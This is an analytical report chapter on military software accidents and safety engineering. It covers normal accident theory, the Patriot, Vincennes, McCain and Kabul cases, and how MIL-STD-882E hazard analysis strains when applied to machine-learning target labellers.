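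In Iraq, fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had become used to going in earlier. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters and were using an identification code that was correct only outside the zone. The radar plane's crew had come to regard helicopters as largely someone else's responsibility. Each habit had seemed reasonable to the people who had it. Officials adopted hundreds of remedies after the accident, but Perrow considers them largely irrelevant.

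Snook's account is in tension with the praise for flexible carrier crews. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) notes that high-reliability researchers count experienced operators' freedom to bypass certain procedures as a source of safety. But in Iraq, similar freedom contributed to 26 deaths. One difference is that sailors on a flight deck can see one another adapt, whereas the helicopter crews, fighter pilots and radar controllers worked far apart and belonged to different organisations.

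### What frequent updates change

None of these researchers studied equipment whose behaviour changed every month. Frequent updates affect coupling, experience and habit differently, and not always for the worse.

Suppose two air-defence batteries must agree before either fires, and each misidentifies a certain kind of aircraft once in 100 encounters. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at the same time once in 10,000:

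0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If both batteries use the same model and see nearly the same picture, they may be wrong together almost once in 100 times, so the second battery's agreement is very little evidence that the first is right. Officers could trust the cross-check in 1979 because the satellites and radars did not depend on the computer displaying the false attack. Sending one update to every unit overnight would also give every unit the same new errors at once.

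Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, therefore recommends a mix of different models in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). That would help, but less than the calculation suggests, because an input that an enemy designs to fool one model often fools others. Different models can also give a commander conflicting answers, and the commander then has to know which to believe. GAO criticised a similar inconsistency in 1985, when NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Giving an update to a few units first limits the damage if the update is faulty, but temporarily leaves neighbouring units with different versions. A military can thus loosen the coupling between its units only by accepting more complexity.

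Updates also threaten the knowledge that reliable organisations depend on. Dulac and colleagues quote the carrier researchers' description of people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", thanks to fairly stable technology. Suppose a crew needs three weeks to learn where a model tends to go wrong, and a new model arrives every 30 days. The crew then knows the current model's weaknesses for only nine days out of every 30. A sergeant with ten years' service still knows the terrain and the enemy, but has used the new model no longer than a recruit has, so it is less clear whose judgement to follow.

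Small failures also become harder to notice. Everyone on deck sees a plane miss the arresting wire, but Maas points out that nobody may know what a near miss looks like in an opaque AI system. A correct label on a screen can look the same whether the model scored it far above the alternatives or barely above one of them. On the other hand, a supplier that updates often can correct a fault within weeks of a crew's report, which gives crews who see the fix a good reason to keep reporting.

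Drift becomes more complicated when the system also changes. Suppose a model keeps marking tractors as armoured vehicles, so crews reasonably learn to ignore its marks near farms. Then an update fixes the fault. The crews keep ignoring those marks, which is now dangerous because most of them show real armoured vehicles. An inspector who compared the crews' practice with the manual might not notice the problem, because the manual may describe an even older version of the model.

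People can keep a habit long after the reason for it has gone. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill in which nobody could explain one man's part, until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses, which the guns no longer used. The change from horses happened only once, whereas a model that changes every month can leave behind obsolete habits much faster, and many of them will do more harm than giving one soldier a useless task.

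### Maas's argument and the replies to it

Maas argues that AI is at least as prone to normal accidents as nuclear power or aviation, and that the problem may be worst in the military. Many AI systems are opaque, so operators may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a sensor, the training data or enemy interference. The systems also act quickly and connect to others, so an error can spread before anyone stops it. Developers facing a deadline may keep quiet about small anomalies.

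In Maas's view, civilian users are often protected because they have time to catch a mistake before it does harm and because everyone involved wants to avoid accidents. In battle, people have less time, and the enemy wants the system to fail. Keeping a person in charge is not enough, because that person may approve the machine's suggestions out of habit. A later article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (Maas, 2019), calls assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) adds that the military's mistakes mostly harm other people and that the military is secretive by default.

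Ding replies that several military software accidents came from faults that people knew about and could have fixed, and blames the way armed forces buy and develop software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that disasters such as Chernobyl were not freak accidents, because the hazards were well known and organisations failed to act on them. Perrow would agree about Chernobyl, and he says the same of the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He considers true system accidents far rarer than preventable ones.

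Dulac and colleagues object to the word "inevitable". They argue that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooks ways to remove hazards or simplify a design. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Similarly, a separate program could block any proposed strike near a listed hospital, whatever caused the model's error.

These replies weaken the claim that accidents are inevitable much more than the claim that military AI is prone to them. They also rely partly on hindsight. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find a warning, but they rarely count the similar warnings that no accident followed. The "known hazard" argument is also somewhat weaker when the model keeps changing, because people may not discover a negative flip until after the update has reached every unit.

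Maas's argument is most convincing for fast, connected weapons, such as automatic drone defences, and much less convincing for an office chatbot whose drafts someone reads before sending them. Maas makes a similar exception for decisions that people carry out slowly.

### What a test could settle

Perrow claims that accidents are inevitable but allows them to be very rare, so no accident-free record, however long, could disprove his claim. High-reliability research has a similar weakness if researchers withdraw the "high-reliability" label after an accident, because the label then predicts very little. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel after two crew members failed to question their captain, though their jobs required them to. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes the submarine as changing from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability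 one "in a matter of hours".

Narrower claims are easier to test. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported the theory. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on both theories to study the properties of AI systems near accidents instead of searching for a root cause. An armed force could compare near misses per 1,000 hours of use between similar units that receive monthly and quarterly updates. It could show the same pictures to two units' models and count the errors they share. Researchers could ask crews to predict a model's mistakes before and after an update, to learn whether their experience still applies. Observers could measure drift by comparing daily practice with the written procedure.

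All this requires records of days without accidents as well as days with them. Perrow complains that investigators who blame an accident on two conditions seldom look for places where both were present and nothing happened. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 even NORAD, which ran the missile warning system, did not log false signals from its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

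Sagan's claim about luck is harder to test, because nobody can rerun the November 1979 false alarm with a Soviet missile test under way. Researchers could give officers a simulated false alarm, some in a calm setting and some in a crisis, and compare how readily each group believed it. That would show how much a crisis affects judgement, but not how close the officers in 1979 came to a mistake.

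## What do past military software accidents show about where the fault began?

Many of the faults behind American military software accidents began at the design stage, years before anyone died. Investigators also found causes closer to the accidents, such as a vague warning, an out-of-date manual and a trainer who had received at most an hour of training himself. This mix matters for models that change every month, because frequent updates could either give users more say in the design or take away the little they have.

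### Ding's theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that several of these accidents came from known and fixable faults, and his *Machine Failing* offers an explanation. Armed forces have usually bought software through waterfall development, in which a contractor completes requirements, design, coding, testing and delivery in a fixed sequence. Users mostly first see the software near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so the faults they find tend to stay. In iterative (or agile) development, the contractor works in short cycles of release, feedback and correction, so users can object while changes are still cheap.

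Ding describes three ways in which hearing from users too late leads to accidents. Developers who don't know how crews work under stress build confusing screens and controls. An engineering psychologist told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot control panel could change the settings, and that the Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money. Developers also overlook hidden weaknesses, which appear only when crews use a system in ways the specification did not cover. And when somebody finds a fault, it may be too late or too costly to fix.

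Normal accident theory and high-reliability research both focus on what happens after a system is fielded. Ding looks at earlier stages, citing a study of military aviation accidents that found 70% to 90% of the decisions affecting safety were made at the concept stage. On this view, software can meet every requirement and still fail its users if the requirements were wrong.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was supposed to protect the area but never fired. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's radar was searching the wrong part of the sky because of an error in how its computer handled time.

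When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next, and the radar then examines only a small window around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary arithmetic has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal arithmetic has none for one third, and the computer had room for only 24 binary digits. Its value for 0.1 was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the error was

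360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply that the Scud was flying at 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the last distance would be about 575 metres. The system lost its target once the window had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

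A partial software update during the Gulf conflict may have turned a harmless old flaw in the Patriot into a dangerous one, according to the computer scientist Robert Skeel in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slow by one part in a million, the difference between them is too, and that is harmless. Programmers added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles, but they missed some of the half dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole error of 0.3433 seconds remained. Skeel does not name his informants, but his account explains why the errors did not cancel out, and GAO's does not.

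Engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, where crews would move it often and run it for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place to guard fixed sites. That fits Ding's account of hidden weaknesses, but slow development was not the problem. The Army's project office changed the software six times during the conflict. It received Israeli data on 11 February showing that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours, and it released a corrected version by 16 February. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Ding writes that specialists gave the correction low priority because they doubted that anyone would run a battery for so long, while Army officials told GAO that transport took time to arrange in a war.

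The crew could have managed without the new version by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but it did not say how long that was. Specifying eight hours would probably have helped more than the patch. The office had the Israeli data only because Israeli commanders attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to do so because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

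Nobody can say that the 28 soldiers would otherwise have lived. As Skeel mentions, critics seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and helps direct missiles, had correct data showing that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending.

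The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a battle an operator had to compare altitudes taken at different times, mentally or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that developed Aegis, and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. He told Ding that he had shouted at a manager about the need for an indicator. The managers had some good answers: the screen had little room, more information might overload the crew, and the radar beam was too broad for a reliable calculation. They also said that the Navy had never asked for one. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, and the officers it sent had never operated such a system.

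Jaffe was recalling an argument from nearly 50 years earlier in which he had taken a side, but the official inquiry came to a similar view of the display. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commented in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had "performed as designed". He then recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and do more work on the displays generally.

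Two other features of the design may have misled the crew. The first was the equipment that reads aircraft identification codes. It did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so its search area stayed over the airport, which was also a military airfield, until somebody moved it by hand. One operator reported a military code, which probably led to the F-14 label, but the code may have come from a different plane. The second feature was the way Aegis numbered aircraft. Kristen Dotterway, who reconstructed the events in a 1992 thesis that Ding draws on, suggests that the computer changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and then gave 4474 to an American plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have heard about the American plane, which was descending.

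A better display might still not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the altitude reports probably didn't determine the captain's decision to fire, since he made it within 20 to 30 seconds of the first one. The captain had less than five minutes in all, the plane was heading for the ship, and it had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe had reason to defend the Navy, but he was surely right that a better display would have solved only one of the captain's problems.

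GAO criticised the realism of the Aegis trials in a report published three weeks after the shootdown. The interviews behind the report had ended months before the shootdown, so its evidence about testing is free of hindsight. The Vincennes crew had no advance hints, but crews in the trials did. *Machine Failing* quotes GAO's finding that they could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats beforehand.

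### The Patriots in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that wrecked the battery's radar but hurt nobody. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Ding describes these three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and noted that Patriots fired in only two of the three friendly-fire incidents. By that count, Patriots fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

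Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriots shot down roughly one in every 20,000. Even this low error rate was too high, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Had Patriots mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, they would have had about 41 false targets alongside nine real ones.

These incidents are the clearest example of known faults left unfixed. An aircraft identifies itself as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The board found that this system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to repair it. Testers had also discovered earlier that Patriots could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars. *Machine Failing* reports that nobody corrected this fault or covered it in the operators' training. Ding blames a development sequence,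 dating back to a 1985 contract with the main contractor, Raytheon, that left the crews' experience until last.

Better communication between Raytheon and Patriot crews could have solved only part of this. The board wrote that the problems with identification and the lack of a shared picture of the sky extended well beyond the Patriot. Several air-defence systems, including the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes, were supposed to share what they detected, but the links between them often did not exist. Ding also concedes that the F/A-18 case partly fits normal accident theory. When several nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track, which would have been hard to foresee.

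The Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army trained its crews to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so the design suited the conditions poorly. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

### The McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Miller, Rose and colleagues at ProPublica reconstructed how the crew came to believe it had lost steering although the rudder still worked.

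A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with touch screens made by Northrop Grumman. The system raised more than 60 steering alarms that August, most of them false, and the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted it. That night he put it into backup mode, which had fewer automatic functions. Normal mode requires two sailors to confirm before steering passes between stations, but backup mode lets one station take control alone so that sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

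Sanchez then told one sailor to steer and another to control the speed. While they were dividing the work, somebody moved the steering to the second station by mistake. The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he called out that he had lost steering. Only a small box of green text on each screen showed where control had gone. The controls for the two propellers were also no longer linked, so when an officer ordered the ship to slow down, only the left propeller slowed and the ship swung left. Many of the crew believed that a big red button sent control to the back of the ship, but it gave control to whoever pressed it. Sailors at both ends pressed it and took the steering from each other. The ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

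The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the steering system's backup mode as a contributing factor. Two of its 27 findings are that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by immediately pressing the red button on the bridge. According to a passage from the same investigation quoted by Naval Technology, a sailor can see and feel whether two old-fashioned throttles are moving together.

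Ding argues that nobody consulted the right people. The Navy's own control-design specialists had no part in the new system. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and the Navy decided to bring back physical throttles.

Northrop Grumman kept improving the McCain's system after delivery, so the controls could differ from one destroyer to another, and ProPublica found that the software versions also differed. The McCain's manual was three years out of date. The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found gaps in configuration control (the record of which version each ship has) for bridge navigation systems. Some known faults remained despite the improvements. In 2014 officials learned that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, and they told sailors to delete some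 before the total got that high. Until the survey, crews had very little influence on the many changes they received.

### The Kabul airlift, 2021

As a contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US military directed 2,627 flights and brought out more than 120,000 people. Planners in Qatar had to give every aircraft a precise slot at an airport unused to such traffic. They used Slapshot, a program by Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software organisation. Kessel Run places staff with the planners every day and releases new code every 3.3 hours on average.

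Slapshot stopped loading with a week to go. Colonel Brian Beachkofski, who commanded Kessel Run, gives the timeline in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the Kessel Run* (2022). A staff member in Qatar reported the problem at 2:49 a.m. Boston time, the response began at 4:03, and developers confirmed the cause at 7:09. The programs crashed completely at 8:28, and clearing the files that had filled the disk took 12 minutes. By 9:07 the team had doubled Slapshot's computing power, and at 10:25 it added a feature that split the flights into smaller groups for display. At 4:06 p.m., about 12 hours after the response began, users confirmed that the program worked. Coleman, in *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*, adds that engineers first rehearsed the changes on a separate copy, and that loading times fell from 3–6 minutes to about 3 seconds.

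Kessel Run's engineers already knew that Slapshot could not handle a much larger number of flights, and had put off the repair until the following summer. Iterative development had therefore left a known fault in place, much as waterfall development did with the Patriot. Slapshot was easier to repair once the fault mattered, because its developers could reach both the program and its users within hours.

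Most of this evidence comes from Kessel Run's own commander and press office. *Machine Failing* also quotes a general's praise for a "reliable, adaptable tool", but the US Air Force's *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation* shows that he was describing a different Kessel Run program. This does little to weaken the case, because the same general elsewhere praised the work on Slapshot.

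### Who took the blame

The official report on the USS Vincennes' downing of an Iranian airliner is 153 pages long. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain, nearly 20 to the operators' experience and none to RCA, which had developed the ship's Aegis combat system. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran and found no culpable conduct aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer was criticized for passing on information without checking it properly.

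The US Navy blamed the McCain collision mainly on complacency, over-confidence and disregard for procedure. It charged Sanchez with homicide, then accepted a guilty plea to dereliction of duty. A chief petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offence for failing to train sailors on a system he had studied for an hour at most. The Navy also dismissed or forced out five more senior commanders, four of them admirals. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone involved in developing or deploying the system, and the Navy chose Northrop Grumman to install the improved version.

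Investigators of Patriot accidents were more willing to look beyond the crews. The Army blamed the computer for the Patriot's failure at Dhahran, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. After 2003, the Army began studying how alert Patriot operators were, widened the study to cover 20 years of the system's history, and ended by warning against blaming operators too much. Even so, the Defense Science Board's public summary mentions Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, only in a list of briefings.

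Ding, citing an expert on military accidents, says these inquiries leave out developers because serving officers usually staff them and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment. RCA's absence from the Vincennes report does not prove that RCA was at fault, but it does mean the Navy learned much less about why the ship's display lacked an arrow than about what the captain did in the final five minutes.

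### How far the cases support the theory

All four accidents involved software from waterfall development, but so did most American military software of the time. Suppose that 95% of systems came from waterfall programmes and that the method made no difference to safety. The chance that four accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software is still

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. To show that the method matters, Ding would also need to count the waterfall systems that caused no accidents and the iterative ones that did. The McCain's steering system had been in service on other destroyers since 2011 without a major incident. The Patriots of 2003 engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped every one.

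The USS Fitzgerald offers a rough comparison with the McCain. Two months before the McCain's collision, the Fitzgerald, a destroyer in the same fleet without the new steering system, hit a cargo ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The Navy's review attributed that year's accidents in general to weak seamanship, too many missions for too few ships and a "can do" attitude. Under those conditions, the McCain might have had a collision with any controls, though probably not the one that occurred.

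The successful case is a single mission with different stakes. A fault in Slapshot might have sent a plane up without a tanker to refuel it, or forced it to land in a country that would not accept the passengers. Those outcomes are serious, but the planners had hours to notice a fault, compared with a minute for the Patriot crew. Ding acknowledges this, and doubts that continuous releases would suit nuclear command and control. He says he kept to American cases because he could get interviews and archives in the United States.

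The theory is strongest where records from before an accident show that somebody knew of the fault. Such records exist for the Patriot's identification failures and, to a lesser extent, for Slapshot. The evidence for the missing arrow on the Vincennes is one engineer's memory, and nobody knows whether the arrow would have changed the outcome. The cases make it likely that earlier attention to users would have removed some faults that contributed to deaths, but they are much weaker evidence of how many accidents it would have prevented.

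### Does a model that changes every month count as iterative?

The Pentagon now wants suppliers' newest commercial models within 30 days of release. This seems to be the opposite of waterfall development, and Ding thinks commercial firms' experience with agile methods could help. But *Machine Failing* also warns that using soldiers' experience to improve products made for the general market may cost too much. Ding's cases don't show which consideration matters more, because none involved a product that its maker updated mainly for civilian customers.

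Frequent updates alone did not prevent the accidents at Dhahran, where the Army had changed the software six times, or on the McCain. In Ding's theory, iteration helps because users find faults and get them corrected. Suppose a crew's model is updated every month, but the crew does not ask for the changes, cannot try new versions beforehand and cannot keep the old ones. Each release is then a small waterfall delivery, a finished product that the crew can comment on only afterwards.

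Commercial suppliers learn from their users, but most of those users are not soldiers. Office workers will notice a chatbot's clumsy phrasing long before they notice that it misreads grid references in an artillery report. A few hundred military users may have little influence on a supplier with millions of others, even when secrecy rules allow them to report a failure.

The armed forces have more control over the software around the model, such as the screens, the instructions and the limits on what the model may do. They can develop this software with the crews even when an outside company controls the model itself. One of the repairs at Kabul was of this kind, since splitting the flights into groups changed what the planners saw on their screens. But a screen that crews helped design around one model's weaknesses may not suit the next model.

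A practical test is whether an operator's report can change the next version or stop its release. Slapshot's operators could do this within a day. Crews who have no say over a commercial model cannot, so however new the model is, in Ding's sense it is closer to the McCain's touch screens.

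## How does military hazard analysis work, and where does machine learning break it?

Many of the faults in Ding's accident cases were detectable before the equipment entered service. Hazard analysis is meant to find such faults early, through a systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that control them. American programmes follow the procedure in the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Most of that procedure works about as well on a learning system as on a truck. It fails where engineers have to examine the software itself, because the checks depend on people having written the rules the software follows.

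### One hazard, eight steps

A hazard analysis might cover an image model that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video and labels each one "military" or "civilian". An operator watches the screen and can nominate a vehicle for attack. Under the Department of Defense standard, the programme manager and the company first document their approach and set up a shared log of each hazard, its ratings, the measures against it and the decisions to accept the remaining risk. They then search the hardware, software, people and places of use for hazards. One hazard is that the screen shows a civilian vehicle as military. The accident it could cause is an attack on the people inside.

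The 2012 text already counted any unintended death as an accident. Change 1, a September 2023 amendment, added a definition of civilian harm and required programmes to include it in the requirements they pass down to suppliers (DeLuca and Vega, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, 2024).

Next, engineers rate the hazard. An accident is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could partly disable someone for life, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost someone at least a day's work or do $100,000 of damage, and Negligible ones do less. (Each category also has a level of environmental damage.) Engineers combine the severity with a probability to get the risk level:

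| Probability (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

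A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. The figures come from an optional appendix, and the rating they give depends on what is counted. Suppose the labeller would cause one wrongful attack for every 200,000 vehicles it labels, and it labels 10,000 a month. Counted per vehicle, the accident is Remote and the risk is Serious. Counted per month, the chance of an accident is about 5%, which makes it Probable and the risk High. A programme must document the definition it uses but is largely free to choose it. The upper limit of the Remote band is also a thousand times its lower limit, so a supplier could make a model a hundred times safer without changing its rating.

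The manager and the company then choose measures to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference. For the labeller, they might consider these:

1. Remove the hazard by design. The model marks only "vehicle" and leaves people to judge what kind.
2. Alter the design to make the accident rarer or less severe. The model labels a vehicle "military" only after seeing it from two angles.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident. The crew can abort the weapon after launch.
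4. Add a warning. The screen flashes when the picture is too poor to trust.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment. Instructors teach operators that tractors can fool the model.

*Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) quotes proposals for aborting after launch and for weapons whose explosive power the crew can adjust, both from the plan that led to Change 1. An instruction to "check every label" is among the lowest-ranked safety measures, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical. Training cannot justify rating a hazard as Eliminated.

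Engineers must next use analysis, inspection, demonstration or testing to verify that each measure is in place and works. An official then accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A separate Pentagon instruction sets the official's rank, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users must formally agree.

After fielding, the programme office maintains the log for the rest of the system's life. It must consider changes to the software, the users and the missions, and an official must accept the risk again if it proves higher than previously thought. The drafters clearly expected systems to change, but they also assumed that safety staff would hear of each change and could work out its effects.

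### How software gets its rating

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps. The standard's drafters conceded that nobody can do this for a piece of software, which is usually written for one purpose. They therefore replaced probability with the amount of control the software has. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity of the worst accident. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5:

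| Control category | Meaning | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing can safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
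| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no information that affects it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, or how much analysis and testing engineers must do, and does not measure risk. For index 1, they must analyse the requirements, the architecture (how the parts fit together), the detailed design and the code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires nothing more once a safety engineer has confirmed the rating.

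A manager who skips the work has to record the gap as a risk, rated High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask the right official to accept the risk.

### "Advice" that nobody has time to refuse

Suppose the company describes its vehicle labeller as advice because the operator decides what to do with each label. That description suggests the Influential category. Since a wrong label could kill, the index for that category is 3, which doesn't require anyone to examine the design or the code.

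This rating is doubtful even when the operator has plenty of time. The Influential category covers "information of a safety-related nature", but elsewhere the standard uses "safety-related" only for Marginal and Negligible accidents, and calls information that could get people killed "safety-critical". *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) concludes that the most lenient category for software supplying safety-critical information is Redundant fault tolerant, which gives index 2. The labeller would qualify only if it had several independent safeguards, such as a second type of sensor and an analyst who checks other intelligence about the place. However, the matrix has an entry for Influential software with Catastrophic consequences, which a company can cite if it wants the easier rating.

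Now suppose that eight vehicles a minute appear on the screen, and that the operator needs 20 seconds to check a label against the raw video. There is time to check three:

60 ÷ 20 = 3

The operator has to take the other five on trust, and so is no safeguard for them. An officer further along who sees only the same screen is not an independent safeguard either. The labeller now fits the part of the Semi-autonomous category that covers urgent displays. Some engineers might call it Autonomous, though it controls no hardware itself. The index is 1 in either category.

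| Description of the labeller | Control category | Index | Analysis required, besides in-depth testing | Risk recorded if nobody does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | Influential | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Medium |
| Information with several independent safeguards | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
| Labels the operator has no time to check | Semi-autonomous or Autonomous | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |

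The model is the same in all three rows, but the equipment, people and workload around it differ. A sound analysis would therefore measure the operator's time at the busiest moment expected, and measure it again if an update made the model mark more vehicles.

The standard's wording is muddled on this point. A note to the Semi-autonomous category assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time needed for an adequate response. Taken literally, this means the operator has at most just enough time to respond, and often too little. The intended meaning is presumably the reverse. In their study for the Navy, Kroll and Berzins ask better questions, namely whether people can override a decision, whether they can stop its effect in time, and whether they will notice that the system has failed.

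The operator's lack of time also changes the rating of any defect that testers find. The standard's optional guidance bases the rating on the number of independent safeguards between a software defect and a deadly accident. The risk is Medium with two safeguards left, Serious with one, and High with none. If a hurried operator was the only safeguard, no longer counting that person raises the defect's rating from Serious to High.

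### Where a trained model defeats the checks

To analyse requirements, engineers need a written account of what the software should do. Programmes use learned models to recognise things like military lorries because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make one. Kroll and Berzins explain that the specification of such a model is implicit in its training data and in the objective that developers set for training. Engineers can check whether the model reproduces the labels on its pictures, but some of those labels may be wrong. They can also easily test a requirement to identify 97% of vehicles correctly, but as the example of the snow pictures showed, a model can meet it and still be dangerous in one kind of weather.

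The list of vehicles is also never complete. A labeller trained on 20 kinds of vehicle will eventually encounter a 21st. Kroll and Berzins point out that the model must give a wrong answer in that case unless it has a category for "none of the above", and that it is hard to say how reliably it will use one. They suggest that engineers find out early whether a system will work in a closed world, such as a gate that admits 50 known employees, or an open one where, as on a battlefield, it will encounter things outside its categories.

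A more basic problem is that code review doesn't show what a model has learned. For software at index 1, engineers usually test that each condition in the program can affect the outcome by itself. This is useful when those conditions are the rules that determine the outcome. But suppose developers train two copies of the labeller, one on correct labels and the other with "military" and "civilian" swapped throughout. Both copies have identical code and would pass the same review, because they differ only in their learned parameters.

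Testing every possible input would take too long, even for a tiny image. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing the full level-of-rigor work for a learned function with index 1 is probably impossible.

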